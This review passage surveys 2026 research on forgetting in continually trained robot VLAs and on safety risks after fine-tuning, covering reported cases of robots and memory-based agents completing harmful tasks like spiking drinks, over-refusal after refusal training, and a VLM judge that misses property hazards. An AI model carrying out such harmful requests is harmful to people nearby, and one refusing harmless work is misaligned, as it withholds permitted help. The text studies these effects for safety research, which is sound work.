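Four studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how much updated models forget. Two from March found that large pretrained models forget very little. A May study on physical robots found severe forgetting unless the training was set up carefully. A November study repeated one of the March experiments and got the same result, but then found that the model could no longer do many of the old tasks when conditions changed.

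### Measuring what a robot has lost

All four groups trained a model on several tasks in turn and retested the earlier tasks along the way. The usual measure of forgetting is negative backward transfer:

F = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ [c(k, k) − mean of c(k, τ) for τ = k+1 to K], with k running from 1 to K − 1

K is the number of tasks, and c(k, τ) is the success rate on task k after training through task τ. Zero means no loss, and a negative value means that success rates on old tasks improved.

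*Beyond Expert Replay* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real-robot example with three tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, from 20 trials each.

| After training on | Orange onto cutting board | Starfruit onto plate | Orange into bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 90 | | |
| Second task | 75 | 95 | |
| Third task | 20 | 60 | 100 |

The first task averaged 47.5% in the two later tests, a loss of 42.5 points. The second lost 35 points, so F is 38.75.

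Some researchers measure the drop on each task using only the final model, which would give (70 + 35)/2 = 52.5 for the same robot. Others divide by K instead of K − 1, which would give 25.8. Differences of a few points between studies therefore mean little. The measure also favors models that learn badly, since they have less performance to lose.

### Keeping some of the old data

The simplest remedy for forgetting is experience replay, in which engineers keep some recordings of each old task and mix them into the training data for the new one. An update that would spoil an old skill increases the training error on those recordings, so training tends to avoid it.

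Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested replay on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. They trained π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 to imitate demonstrations of ten tasks in turn, and repeated this for four sets of tasks. In the main experiment, they kept 1,000 frames per old task, or about 15–20% of its data, and drew half of each training batch from these frames. The table shows the average loss in percentage points on three of the four sets.

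| Old data kept per task | π0 | GR00T N1.5 | Three small policies without robot pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 frames (about 20%) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 10–26 |
| 100 frames (about 2%) | 12 | 18 | 46–52 |
| 10 frames (about 0.2%) | 58 | 75 | 60–78 |

The fourth set, whose tasks take place in more varied scenes, was harder. With 100 frames per task, π0 lost 23 points on it and GR00T lost 53.

The resistance to forgetting described in the paper's title depends on replay. Without replay, π0 lost 70 and 56 points on the two sets Liu and colleagues tried, and GR00T lost 75 and 76. Penalising changes to weights that had mattered for earlier tasks barely helped. GR00T forgot this much even though its vision-language network was frozen throughout, as the corresponding network is during the online stage of Learning While Deploying. Freezing that network therefore doesn't by itself protect skills stored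 in the part of the model that generates actions.

Pretraining seems to help the model learn and remember at the same time. With 1,000 frames per task, a version of π0 trained from scratch also forgot nothing, but it averaged 66% success on three sets, compared with 86% for the pretrained model.

Lost skills also came back quickly. When Liu and colleagues retrained π0 on a forgotten task, it regained its best performance in 6–11% of the original training steps, while a small policy needed 33–187%. Much of the old knowledge had evidently survived in the VLA. An engineer who still has the demonstrations can therefore restore a skill with less training, but the robot will fail at the task until then.

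### What a small store leaves unprotected

In the orange experiment, Chen and colleagues replayed 100 frames per old task. The robot's failures were systematic. In 12 of the 20 final tests of the first task, the old instruction, which named the cutting board, triggered the newer habit of moving the orange towards the bowl.

They looked for the cause in simulation by comparing a model's predicted velocities before and after it learned a new task. With the same instruction from an earlier task, the predictions changed 22 times as much on frames outside the replay store as on stored frames in one run, and 68 times as much in another. Replay had kept the model's behaviour steady on the stored frames, but its behaviour on other frames had drifted.

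The remedy uses a frozen copy of the model from just before the new task. During training, both models receive images from the new task with an old instruction, and the updated model learns to match the copy's output. The copy's output may be wrong, but matching it discourages the updated model from performing the new task when given the old instruction. On the real robot, this reduced the loss from 38.8 to 10.0 points with the same 100 stored frames per task.

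The choice of frames to replay also matters. *PHASER* (2026) argues that drawing frames evenly leaves too few from short but critical moments, such as closing the gripper. Choosing frames by task phase, and replaying more from tasks the model was forgetting, raised average success by up to 31% over ordinary replay with the same amount of data.

### Reinforcement learning without any old data

The other March study, *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026), used no replay. It trained OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on three LIBERO sets of five tasks each. The training method was GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

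The model lost 0.3 points on one set and 1.0 on another, and gained 2.4 on the third. These figures compare each task with the final model only. Hu and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time on the first set. The table shows the loss in percentage points and the final success rates in percent.

| Version | Loss on earlier tasks | Success on the five trained tasks | Success on five untrained tasks |
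|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.3 | 81.2 | 57.1 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 29.9 | 1.1 |
| All weights trained, instead of low-rank updates | 40.9 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Small network instead of the VLA | 11.4 | 13.1 | 0.0 |

The small network's loss of 11.4 points looks mild only because the network learned so little. Its average success was 66.8% before this training began.

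**On-policy learning** means training a model on attempts by its current policy. Suppose a model grips a bowl by the rim once in 1,000 attempts. A hundred attempts will probably include no rim grip, so reinforcement learning will strengthen some other grip that the model already uses. Training on a demonstration of the rim grip pushes the model towards that grip immediately, however rarely the model uses it. Such a large change is more likely to disturb other skills.

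**Low-rank updates**, known as LoRA, leave each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and add the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + B · A

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 262,144 numbers. The low rank restricts the directions in which the matrix can change, and therefore how a new task can disturb old ones.

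The restriction may not be the whole explanation. When Hu and colleagues raised the rank to 512, the updates spread over nearly as many directions as in full training, yet the model lost only 0.6 points. The total change was about a tenth as large as in full training and more even across the network, whereas full training changed some layers heavily. They kept the other settings the same in the full-training run, so a lower learning rate might have reduced forgetting there.

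A large pretrained model has so many weights that two randomly chosen directions of change are almost at right angles, which leaves room to learn a new task without disturbing old ones. Hu and colleagues estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a new task's updates would disturb what the model had learned in pretraining. The estimate was 0.02 for the VLA and 0.16 for the small network.

The result held for three other task orders and for a sequence of 30 tasks. It also held for π0 in a different simulator, although models that generate actions from noise often needed tighter limits, such as a lower rank.

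But the training tasks were a fairly easy test of forgetting. In the set used for the table, every task was to put a black bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's starting position changed. Hu and colleagues also chose tasks that the model could already do some of the time, so it was refining skills rather than learning new ones. The model also made 10,240 attempts per task on two of the sets, more than AgiBot's 96 robots made in their whole phone-packing run.

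Evidence from outside robotics suggests that more varied tasks could change the result. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models on five recent kinds of problem, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. A common safeguard penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, but it measures the change only on data from the current task, so it can miss changes in how the model handles old tasks.

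### Ten tasks on a physical robot

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the March experiments understated forgetting. Simulated tasks resemble one another, the models may have been pretrained on similar data, and the researchers calculated the range of movements from all the tasks in advance. A company updating a robot in use can't do that, because it doesn't know what the robot will have to learn next.

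One experiment trained all the weights of π0.5 by imitation on a sequence of five one-armed tasks, such as hanging a cup and folding a towel, and separately on a sequence of five two-armed tasks, such as packing a bag. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with credit for each completed step. Without replay, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 81.0 points in the one-armed sequence and 68.6 in the two-armed one, and by the end the robot scored 0 at hanging the cup. With replay, scores on earlier tasks rose by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 points, respectively.

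The store held as many recordings as 20% of one task's demonstrations, split among all the old tasks. While the robot learned its fifth one-armed task, this came to 25 recordings of each earlier task. How often training used the store mattered more than its size. Drawing one batch in five from the store worked well. At one in 20, performance on earlier tasks fell by 21.1 points. At one in two, it rose by 8.7 points, but the robot learned new tasks less well. With the store cut to one recording per old task, the loss was only 9.0 points.

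A single recording is a complete example of the task, with many frames in order. The ten scattered frames in Liu and colleagues' smallest store could miss whole steps, so storing the same percentage of data may not protect against forgetting equally well in the two studies.

### When the same output means a different movement

Replay also depends on action normalisation, which converts each joint's movements to a common scale. Zhu and colleagues use the range that covers the middle 98% of movements:

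ã = 2 · (a − low)/(high − low) − 1

Here a is the real movement and ã is the number the model learns to output. Suppose the first task's movements range from −0.1 to 0.1, so the model learns to output 0.5 for a movement of 0.05. If engineers then update the range to run from −0.4 to 0.4 for a new task, the robot converts an output of 0.5 into a movement of 0.2, four times as far as before, although the model's weights haven't changed.

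Zhu and colleagues got the best results by calculating the range from the first task and keeping it. Their September follow-up, *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), shows that this worked partly because of the order of the tasks. When the one-armed sequence started with pressing a button instead of stacking bowls, the average final score fell from 97.2 to 45.7. For the two-armed tasks, a different order reduced it from 97.2 to 68.0.

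Most of this was not forgetting. In the reordered one-armed sequence, the robot kept its scores on the earlier tasks but never learned some of the later ones properly. Pressing a button takes small movements, so scaling movements to that narrow range turned the larger movements of later tasks into extreme targets. Recalculating the range at every stage did cause forgetting, with an average loss of 22.7 points even with replay.

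To solve this, Hong and colleagues recorded eight general-purpose movement sequences before any task training, calculated the range from them and kept it fixed. The final score averaged 95.3 over four task sequences. A range 2.5 times as wide lowered the score by about 24 points in both task sequences they tested, so the calibration movements have to match the robot's future work reasonably well.

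Switching between one and two arms also made replay harder to set up. When Zhu and colleagues alternated all ten tasks, their usual settings caused severe losses on two-armed tasks. To limit the average loss to 2.7 points, they had to take 30% of batches from the store and favour two-armed recordings by two to one. A company adding an unfamiliar kind of task might also need to adjust its replay settings, and would find this out only by retesting the old tasks.

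### Old tasks under new conditions

*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) repeated Liu and colleagues' π0 experiment with 1,000 stored frames per task. It then tested the same tasks with seven kinds of change, including different lighting, a moved camera, a different starting position for the arm and a reworded instruction. The table shows success rates in percent just after the model learned each task, and the later loss in percentage points.

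| What varies between tasks | Success, usual conditions | Later loss | Success, changed conditions | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the bowl starts | 79 | 2.6 | 52 | 40 |
| Which object to move | 91 | −0.5 | 64 | 48 |
| The goal | 72 | −1.7 | 47 | 42 |
| Everything, including the scene | 56 | −3.6 | 18 | 16 |

Under the usual conditions, the model forgot almost nothing. Under changed conditions, it often failed completely at a task after learning just one or two more. The last row has the smallest loss only because the model could do so little to begin with, and it lost nearly all of that ability.

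To find where the network had changed, Ruiz and colleagues compared its internal features when it first learned a task with those at the end of training. The image encoder's features drifted only slightly more under changed conditions than under the usual ones. This extra drift was small but consistent in the features that combine images with words, and largest in the action expert.

By contrast, Liu and colleagues had earlier combined parts of π0 from before and after it learned a new task with only ten frames stored per old task. Using the newer vision-language network lowered performance on the old task more than using the newer action expert did. The two findings can both be right because the action expert works from the vision-language network's output. A small change in that output could disrupt the action expert and cause a larger change in its features.

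Ruiz and colleagues also checked whether the model had lost the information it needed. They fitted a linear formula to predict an object's position from the model's features under the usual conditions. This formula failed under changed conditions, but a new one fitted to those conditions recovered much of the information. The model still represented where the object was, but in a form the old formula couldn't use. This fits with the quick recovery of lost skills in the earlier experiment.

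They suspect replay narrows the model because the stored recordings cover only the usual conditions. They didn't test whether adding more varied recordings would prevent the loss, and the results come from one model and one training run.

### Why the studies disagree

Liu and colleagues' conclusions about forgetting sound opposed to Zhu and colleagues', mainly because one paper emphasises the result with replay and the other the danger without it. The move from simulation to real robots explains less of the difference than it seems to. With imitation and no replay, models lost 56–76 points in Liu and colleagues' simulations and 69–81 on Zhu and colleagues' robot, but the two groups scored tasks differently, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. Both groups found that replay almost eliminated the loss.

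The training method matters much more. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, switching from reinforcement learning to imitation raised the loss from 0.3 to 78.7 points on the same tasks. This is good evidence for on-policy learning in simulation, but nobody in these studies repeated the comparison on a physical robot. The result also doesn't apply directly to Recap or Learning While Deploying, which also train on stored attempts and human corrections. Recap restarts from the pretrained model in each round, which stops losses from building up, but each specialist could still lose skills outside its own task.

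Test conditions explain the November result. Ruiz and colleagues reproduced Liu and colleagues' result and added a harder test, so the two findings are consistent. It is unclear whether models trained with reinforcement learning would pass that test. Hu and colleagues' models got slightly better at tasks they hadn't trained on, which is encouraging. The researchers also varied the camera, lighting and robot position between training tasks, but they didn't retest a learned task under conditions different from those it was learned in.

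No study has followed one working robot through months of updates. The longest task sequences in the studies covered here were 30 in simulation and ten on a physical robot, and each task had a clear start and finish. A robot in a laundry would receive many small updates to overlapping skills while its cameras shifted and its grippers wore down. Its engineers would have to decide which recordings to keep without knowing which skills the next update would damage. If they kept no recordings of a skill and didn't retest it, such as stopping when a hand gets in the way, the robot could lose that skill without anyone noticing until the robot needed it.

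## How training on harmless tasks can make a robot less safe

A robot can also become more dangerous without losing any skills. If practice makes it better at putting things on a stove, it may also get better at putting a phone on a hot stove. To avoid the harm, the robot would have to decline the request. Developers train chatbots to decline requests, but a VLA outputs only movements, so the closest it can come to refusing is to hold still or back away.

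Two studies from April 2026 tested whether learning from harmless tasks makes harmful behaviour more likely. One fine-tuned VLAs on demonstrations, and the other gave language-model agents a memory of their past tasks.

### The same movement with a harmful result

A robot that fails to put a power bank on a stove may have responded to the danger or simply dropped the power bank. To tell these apart, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao et al., 2026) pairs each harmful task with harmless ones that need the same kind of movement. In one pair, the robot starts from the same layout and uses the same skill to pick up a power bank and put it on either a tray or a stovetop. Only the target and the instruction differ. A robot that completes the tray task but not the stovetop task might be showing caution, while one that completes both has the skill but no caution.

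Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten harmless tasks, with no harmful instructions. They ran about 150 simulated attempts at each harmful task and 150 at its harmless versions. Besides completed tasks, they counted attempts that reached a "commit" point, just before the harm becomes hard to reverse. For example, if a robot carries a power bank to the stove but drops it at the last moment, the attempt counts as reaching the commit point but not as completing the task.

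The table shows the results after training, in percent, averaged over the ten pairs.

| Model | Harmless task completed | Harmful task completed | Harmless task, commit point reached | Harmful task, commit point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 | 6 | 14 | 13 |
| VLA-Adapter | 25 | 22 | 53 | 44 |
| NORA | 28 | 23 | 68 | 50 |
| π0 | 36 | 33 | 66 | 61 |

The models that were better at harmless tasks also completed more harmful ones. π0 completed about nine harmful tasks for every ten harmless ones. The gap was widest for microwaving an egg, which π0 did 7% of the time, compared with 18% for the harmless version. The harmful instructions were unfamiliar and could have been harder to follow, so the experiment can't show whether caution or difficulty caused these differences.

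### Before and after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also tested copies of the models saved early in fine-tuning. On a task that involved spiking a drink, π0 rose from 0% early on to 34% at the end, NORA from 2% to 27%, VLA-Adapter from 1% to 18% and OpenVLA-OFT from 0% to 5%. The researchers call this pattern "hazard amplification".

The early models did less harm because they could barely do any of the tasks, including the harmless ones. π0 completed the harmless version of a task with a pet's food bowl only 4% of the time early on, compared with 36% at the end. Fine-tuning therefore made the robot more capable without teaching it to refuse harmful tasks, which it hadn't been refusing before either. The risk to people nearby still rises, but it needs a different remedy, because going back to the earlier model would only make the robot clumsy again.

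The problem also appeared on a real robot arm running π0. Chen and colleagues ran 100 trials for each instruction, using an unplugged power strip, an unlit cigarette and, in place of a baby, a soft mannequin. They tested one version trained only on harmless tasks and another trained on refusals as well. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each version completed the task.

| Task | Harmless, no refusals in training | Harmful, no refusals in training | Harmless, refusals added | Harmful, refusals added |
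|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over an object | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Inserting an object | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Discarding valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

Trained without refusals, the robot handed the mannequin dangerous objects nearly as often as harmless ones. The real-robot test didn't include an early version of the model, so it confirms that the trained robot does harm but doesn't show harmful behavior increasing during training.

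### Teaching a robot to back away

Chen and colleagues created the refusal examples with software that plans a short movement for each harmful instruction. The robot approaches the work area as if to do the task, then returns to its resting position before the commit point. They mixed these recordings with an equal number of harmless demonstrations.

In simulation, this cut π0's harmful completions from 33% to 4%, and the share of harmful attempts that reached the commit point from 61% to 6%. VLA-Adapter's harmful completions fell from 22% to 1%. Neither model got worse at the harmless tasks on average. On the real arm, harmful completions fell from 198 in 500 trials to 2, again with no loss in average performance. Performance fell on some harmless tasks, such as discarding ordinary objects, but improved on others.

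The loss of performance on harmless tasks may not stay small outside these tests, because the models had trained on the harmless tasks used. A robot that learned to back away whenever an instruction mentions a power strip would pass the test but might also refuse to dust one. The remaining failures point to this kind of shortcut, because they were concentrated in pairs of harmful and harmless tasks that looked or sounded alike, including handing objects to a baby.

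In other kinds of model, refusal training can have side effects that appear later. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests, both when answering questions and when locating things in an image. After fine-tuning, the model refused 24.7% of harmless requests on a separate benchmark, up from 15.3%.

### A second model as judge

Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the VLA unchanged and having a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, check each task. It received the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned interaction, then either allowed the VLA's movements or made the robot hold still. Each check took about three seconds, so the system ran one at the start and another about every 20 control steps.

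The judge caught 77% of harmful tasks and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless ones, averaged over seven types of hazard. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every property hazard, such as throwing away a ring. In the fire category, it also blocked a third of the harmless tasks. When given only the text of the request, without an image, it caught more harmful tasks overall but also blocked more harmless ones.

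These figures measure the judge's decisions rather than the harm a supervised robot would do. They still suggest a different trade-off from refusal training. The judge needs no new robot data and can be replaced without retraining the VLA, but it blocks some useful work from the start and can't prevent harm it fails to recognize.

### Agents that learn from written lessons

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that plan household tasks in text. Given a goal, the agent writes a list of steps such as "find candle, pick candle, turn on candle", and a simulator carries them out. The language model's weights never change, but the agent has a memory of lessons drawn from earlier tasks. Before the agent plans a new task, the system adds the three most relevant lessons to the model's input.

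The agents built up their memories on 269 harmless household tasks. Zhao and colleagues then gave them 269 harmful tasks and used GPT-4o to judge whether the agents complied. They tried two kinds of memory. One was a fixed set of lessons prepared in advance. The other grew as the agent worked, and they tested the agent's safety every 20 steps.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the agents carried out. For the last column, the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount.

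| Language model | No memory | Fixed memory | Growing memory | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 29.0 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 27.9 | | |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.4 | 29.0 | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

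Fixed memory raised compliance with harmful requests in all seven models, by 3.3 to 11.9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out about 24 more of the 269 requests. With a growing memory, compliance rose sharply at first, then levelled off. None of the seven returned to its starting level.

Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent for more than 800 steps on web tasks rather than household ones, and its compliance rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This suggests that the effect can last, but the rise was small and comes from a single run with one language model.

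One example shows how a harmless lesson can contribute to harm. An agent had to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. Its memory included advice to find and activate important objects, such as lights, and to break a task into steps. The agent cited this advice, which didn't mention fire, then planned to light the candle and shut it in the cabinet.

### Why the percentages don't carry over to VLAs

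The results from these text agents don't predict how much a VLA would change. The agents start with a language model that developers have trained to refuse some requests, and experience can weaken that tendency. The VLAs in *HazardArena* showed little sign of a tendency to refuse. The text agents also learn by receiving extra input, whereas Recap and Learning While Deploying change the model's weights.

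The result applies most directly to a robot that uses a language model to plan and a VLA to carry out each step. If the planner stores lessons from its work, a household robot could become more likely to plan something harmful even if its VLA never changes. The same effect might also occur in VLRLA, the method that learns without changing weights, because it too relies on memory. But it might not, because VLRLA's memory records what the robot saw and did rather than written advice.

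### Does experience teach robots to act rather than decline?

Both groups of researchers propose a similar explanation. Demonstrations and lessons from harmless tasks show how to carry out instructions but almost never when to decline them. A model that learns from them becomes better at acting, or more inclined to act, when it shouldn't.

The text-agent experiments support this fairly well. Compliance stayed near its starting level when longer instructions replaced the lessons, so the length of the input doesn't explain the rise. Giving the agents more lessons at once made them comply more often. Zhao and colleagues also added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the memory. Compliance rose when this experience consisted of successful harmful actions. It stayed lower when the experience consisted of refusals, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

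For VLAs, the best test of the missing examples is an even simpler case, in which nobody asks the robot to do anything. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six trained models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, from 200 starting positions each. Every model moved in every attempt, and five of the six completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of attempts. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the models.

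Jang and colleagues then added the missing examples of inaction. They replaced 15% of the instructions in a model's fine-tuning data with blank, vague or random text and trained the model to hold still in response. The model no longer completed any tasks when given such text, and its success on normal instructions hardly changed. However, the arm still drifted in some versions, and it still started moving when the instruction was impossible to carry out. Examples of inaction therefore help mainly with the kinds of instruction they cover.

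### Other explanations

Greater ability explains much of the *HazardArena* result without any change in willingness. It also explains some of the text agents' behaviour. Zhao and colleagues had people examine cases in which lessons turned a safe response into a harmful one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly fixed the format of the plan. The agent's earlier output had been unusable, and better formatting let the harmful plan work. Most cases had another cause, so greater ability alone does not explain the rise in harmful responses.

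A VLA may also respond too little to the meaning of an instruction. Jang and colleagues found that two models used the instruction to choose a task, but when it described an impossible action, they still completed some task in 61% to 73% of attempts. A robot that does whatever the scene suggests could complete a harmful task without the danger affecting its behavior. If so, refusal examples might work by teaching the robot to associate certain words with backing away, which would fit the remaining failures in *HazardArena*.

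Forgetting is another possible explanation. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes how fine-tuning language models on harmless data, such as mathematics problems and computer code, makes them more likely to comply with harmful requests. It treats this as catastrophic forgetting. Something similar may happen when a vision-language model becomes a VLA. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found that a simple classifier using a model's internal features was worse at telling harmful instructions from harmless ones after robot training than before. But forgetting caused by changes to the weights can't explain Zhao and colleagues' result, because their models' weights stayed the same.

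These causes can occur together, and they need different remedies. Replaying old data might preserve a VLA's refusal habit, but only if the VLA already had one.

### The missing test on physical robots

As of late 2026, no published study appears to measure a VLA's safety before and after reinforcement learning on a physical robot. *HazardArena* used imitation learning, and the weights of Zhao and colleagues' agents didn't change. The wrong-drawer experiment tested robots before and after reinforcement learning, but the training was in simulation and the policies weren't VLAs.

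*SafeDojo* (2026) compares a VLA trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. In simulated tasks with obstacles near the target object, the starting model succeeded 52.1% of the time, but only 39.0% of the time without a collision, so about a quarter of its successes involved one. With rewards for success alone, PPO raised these rates to 54.1% and 39.9%, and one method that used practice in a world model raised them to 60.6% and 44.9%. In both cases, about a quarter of the successes still involved a collision. Methods that penalised collisions reduced that share to about 17%.

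*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the physical safety of 18 VLAs on simulated tabletop tasks, counting faults such as using excessive force or knocking other objects out of place. The two models trained by reinforcement learning avoided these faults in 76.4% and 78.2% of attempts, and the 16 trained by imitation did so in 71.8% to 82.0%. These results don't suggest that reinforcement learning makes VLAs especially unsafe, but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

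Neither study tested whether a robot would refuse a harmful request. The rewards described in earlier sections could discourage refusal. Suppose a policy refuses a harmful request 20% of the time and otherwise carries it out, and the operator marks every completed task as a success. Training that imitates only successes would leave out all the refusals. Recap would penalise the refusals as failures unless the operator marked them as successes.

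Practice on harmless tasks avoids that mistake because the robot never receives a request it should decline. But for the same reason, engineers can't see whether practice has changed how the robot would respond to one. To find out, they would have to give the robot the same harmful requests before and after practice, and count how often it starts to carry them out and how often it finishes.

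## Tests and legal limits for robots that change after release

Recap updates its model in batches, which leaves engineers time to test each update before sending it to the robots. Learning While Deploying and Collective Experience Learning send out new weights while the robots are working, and the published procedure for Learning While Deploying doesn't include testing them first. If an update had made an arm swing too wide in either experiment, the main protection would have been an operator noticing in time.

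Engineers can return to earlier weights, known as rolling back, if they have kept a copy. They can instead switch off a small added network, such as RL Token's actor. Rolling back doesn't remove the recordings the robot made under the faulty model, though. If these stay in a fleet's shared store, the next version may train on them.

### Testing an update before release

Rare faults take many attempts to find. If an update causes a dangerous movement in 1% of attempts, the chance of missing it is 37% with 100 tests and 5% with 300. AgiBot's fleet made about 200 attempts an hour, so 300 tests would take about an hour and a half. A team that retrains its robots weekly has time for that, but Learning While Deploying would have to pause that long after every 50 training steps to test each update.

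A staged release puts the new weights on one robot first, perhaps behind a barrier, and on the others only if that robot works safely. At the average rate of AgiBot's 16 robots, one robot would need about 24 hours to make 300 attempts. This is slower than testing on the whole fleet, but a fault endangers only the people near that robot.

A test that always starts at the beginning of a task can miss a fault. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, compared several ways of training a VLA not to do a prohibited task in simulation. Some of the retrained models left a stove off when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on every time they took over from the original model halfway through. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

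Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the robot to hold its arm still and leave its gripper as it is at every stage of the prohibited task. After a takeover partway through, the robot completed the task in 1.3% of attempts, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and it dropped nothing. With refusal training modelled on *HazardArena*'s, in which the robot returns to its resting position, the figure was 11.6%. Holding still suits only some tasks. A robot already pouring hot water, for example, needs a different way to stop. Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they had checked that holding still worked.

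### Training that switches between the task and safety

Some researchers try to build caution into the training itself. SafeVLA, a method from 2025, does this with a penalty. Training maximises

r − λ · c

Here, r is the task reward and c is a cost the robot incurs when it breaks a safety rule, for example by coming too close to an obstacle. The weight λ rises while the average cost per attempt is above a set budget.

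Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that this limits only the average cost. With a budget of 1 per attempt, 99 attempts with no cost and one with a cost of 100 would be acceptable. They also argue that weighing reward against cost throughout training makes a robot too cautious where there is little danger.

Their method instead estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. It uses a safety margin, ℓ, which is positive when the robot is keeping to the rules and negative when it is breaking them. The value of a situation is the worst margin the robot would encounter if it acted as safely as possible from then on:

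V(s) = max over policies of [min over t of γᵗ · ℓ(sₜ)]

As before, γ is the discount. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a wall two metres away hasn't hit anything yet, so its margin may still be positive. But it can't brake in time to avoid the wall, so its value is negative.

A critic learns to predict this value for each action, using the target

target = (1 − γ) · ℓ(now) + γ · min(ℓ(now), Q(next))

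Suppose a fast-moving arm has a margin of 0.4, the critic predicts −0.2 for the next step, and γ is 0.9. The target is 0.04 − 0.18 = −0.14, so the action gets a negative score before the arm touches anything.

If the policy's usual action in a situation has a safety score above a threshold, training follows the task reward alone. Otherwise, training ignores the task reward and changes the action to raise the safety score. The strength of this correction still depends on the average cost, much as λ does in SafeVLA, but the correction applies only where the critic predicts danger.

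The margins come from a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which rates each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. Tayal and Nambi combine the ratings and calibrate them with one label per attempt, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The finished robot runs only the trained policy, without the critic or the rating model.

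Tayal and Nambi tested the method on five simulated tasks. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without breaking a safety rule.

| Task | SafeVLA success (%) | ShieldVLA success (%) | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car past obstacles | 22 | 32 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Driving a wheeled robot to a coloured ball | 34 | 54 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
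| Finding a place in a house | 59 | 68 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetching an object in a house | 34 | 49 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Reaching past a cylinder with an arm | 34 | 45 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

ShieldVLA reportedly cut the safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA. The figures in the table give a somewhat smaller cut. Averaging the five reductions gives 47%, and comparing the total costs gives 55%. The success rate rose by an average of 13 percentage points.

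On the wheeled robot, most of the safety gain seems to come from the critic and its labels, and only a small part from switching between goals. When Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but used its score as a penalty throughout training instead of switching between goals, the cost was 7.8, compared with 14.6 for SafeVLA. Switching reduced the cost only to 6.9, but it raised the success rate from 33% to 54%.

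Some conflict between safety and usefulness remains. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the ratings with a simple signal for whether the robot had collided, the arm's safety penalty fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but its success rate fell from 45% to 25%.

### Why a learned estimate is not a guarantee

The theory behind ShieldVLA identifies safe situations exactly only if the value of every situation is known. ShieldVLA estimates these values with a critic, a neural network trained on a limited number of attempts. The critic can be wrong, especially about dangers that the robot rarely meets in training, so Tayal and Nambi describe their safety results as empirical rather than formal.

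The critic's labels are also unreliable in difficult cases. Tayal and Nambi tested its ratings on 160 views from the wheeled robot, chosen to include many dangerous ones. They measured how often the critic rated an unsafe view worse than a safe one, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. For views before any contact, the best version of the critic scored 0.608.

The wheeled robot became less safe when the colours and lighting around it changed. Its penalty score for unsafe behaviour rose from 6.9 to 10.7, although SafeVLA's rose more, from 14.6 to 22.7. Tayal and Nambi haven't tried the method on a physical robot. Since the finished robot runs without the critic, a later round of ordinary practice could also weaken its learned caution, and engineers would have to retest its safety.

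### Five layers of protection for each update

Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, survey research on humanoid robots that continue learning after release. They propose that every update pass four checks, within limits set by people:

1. **Size.** The update may change the robot only by a limited amount, so that any harm is easier to detect and reverse.
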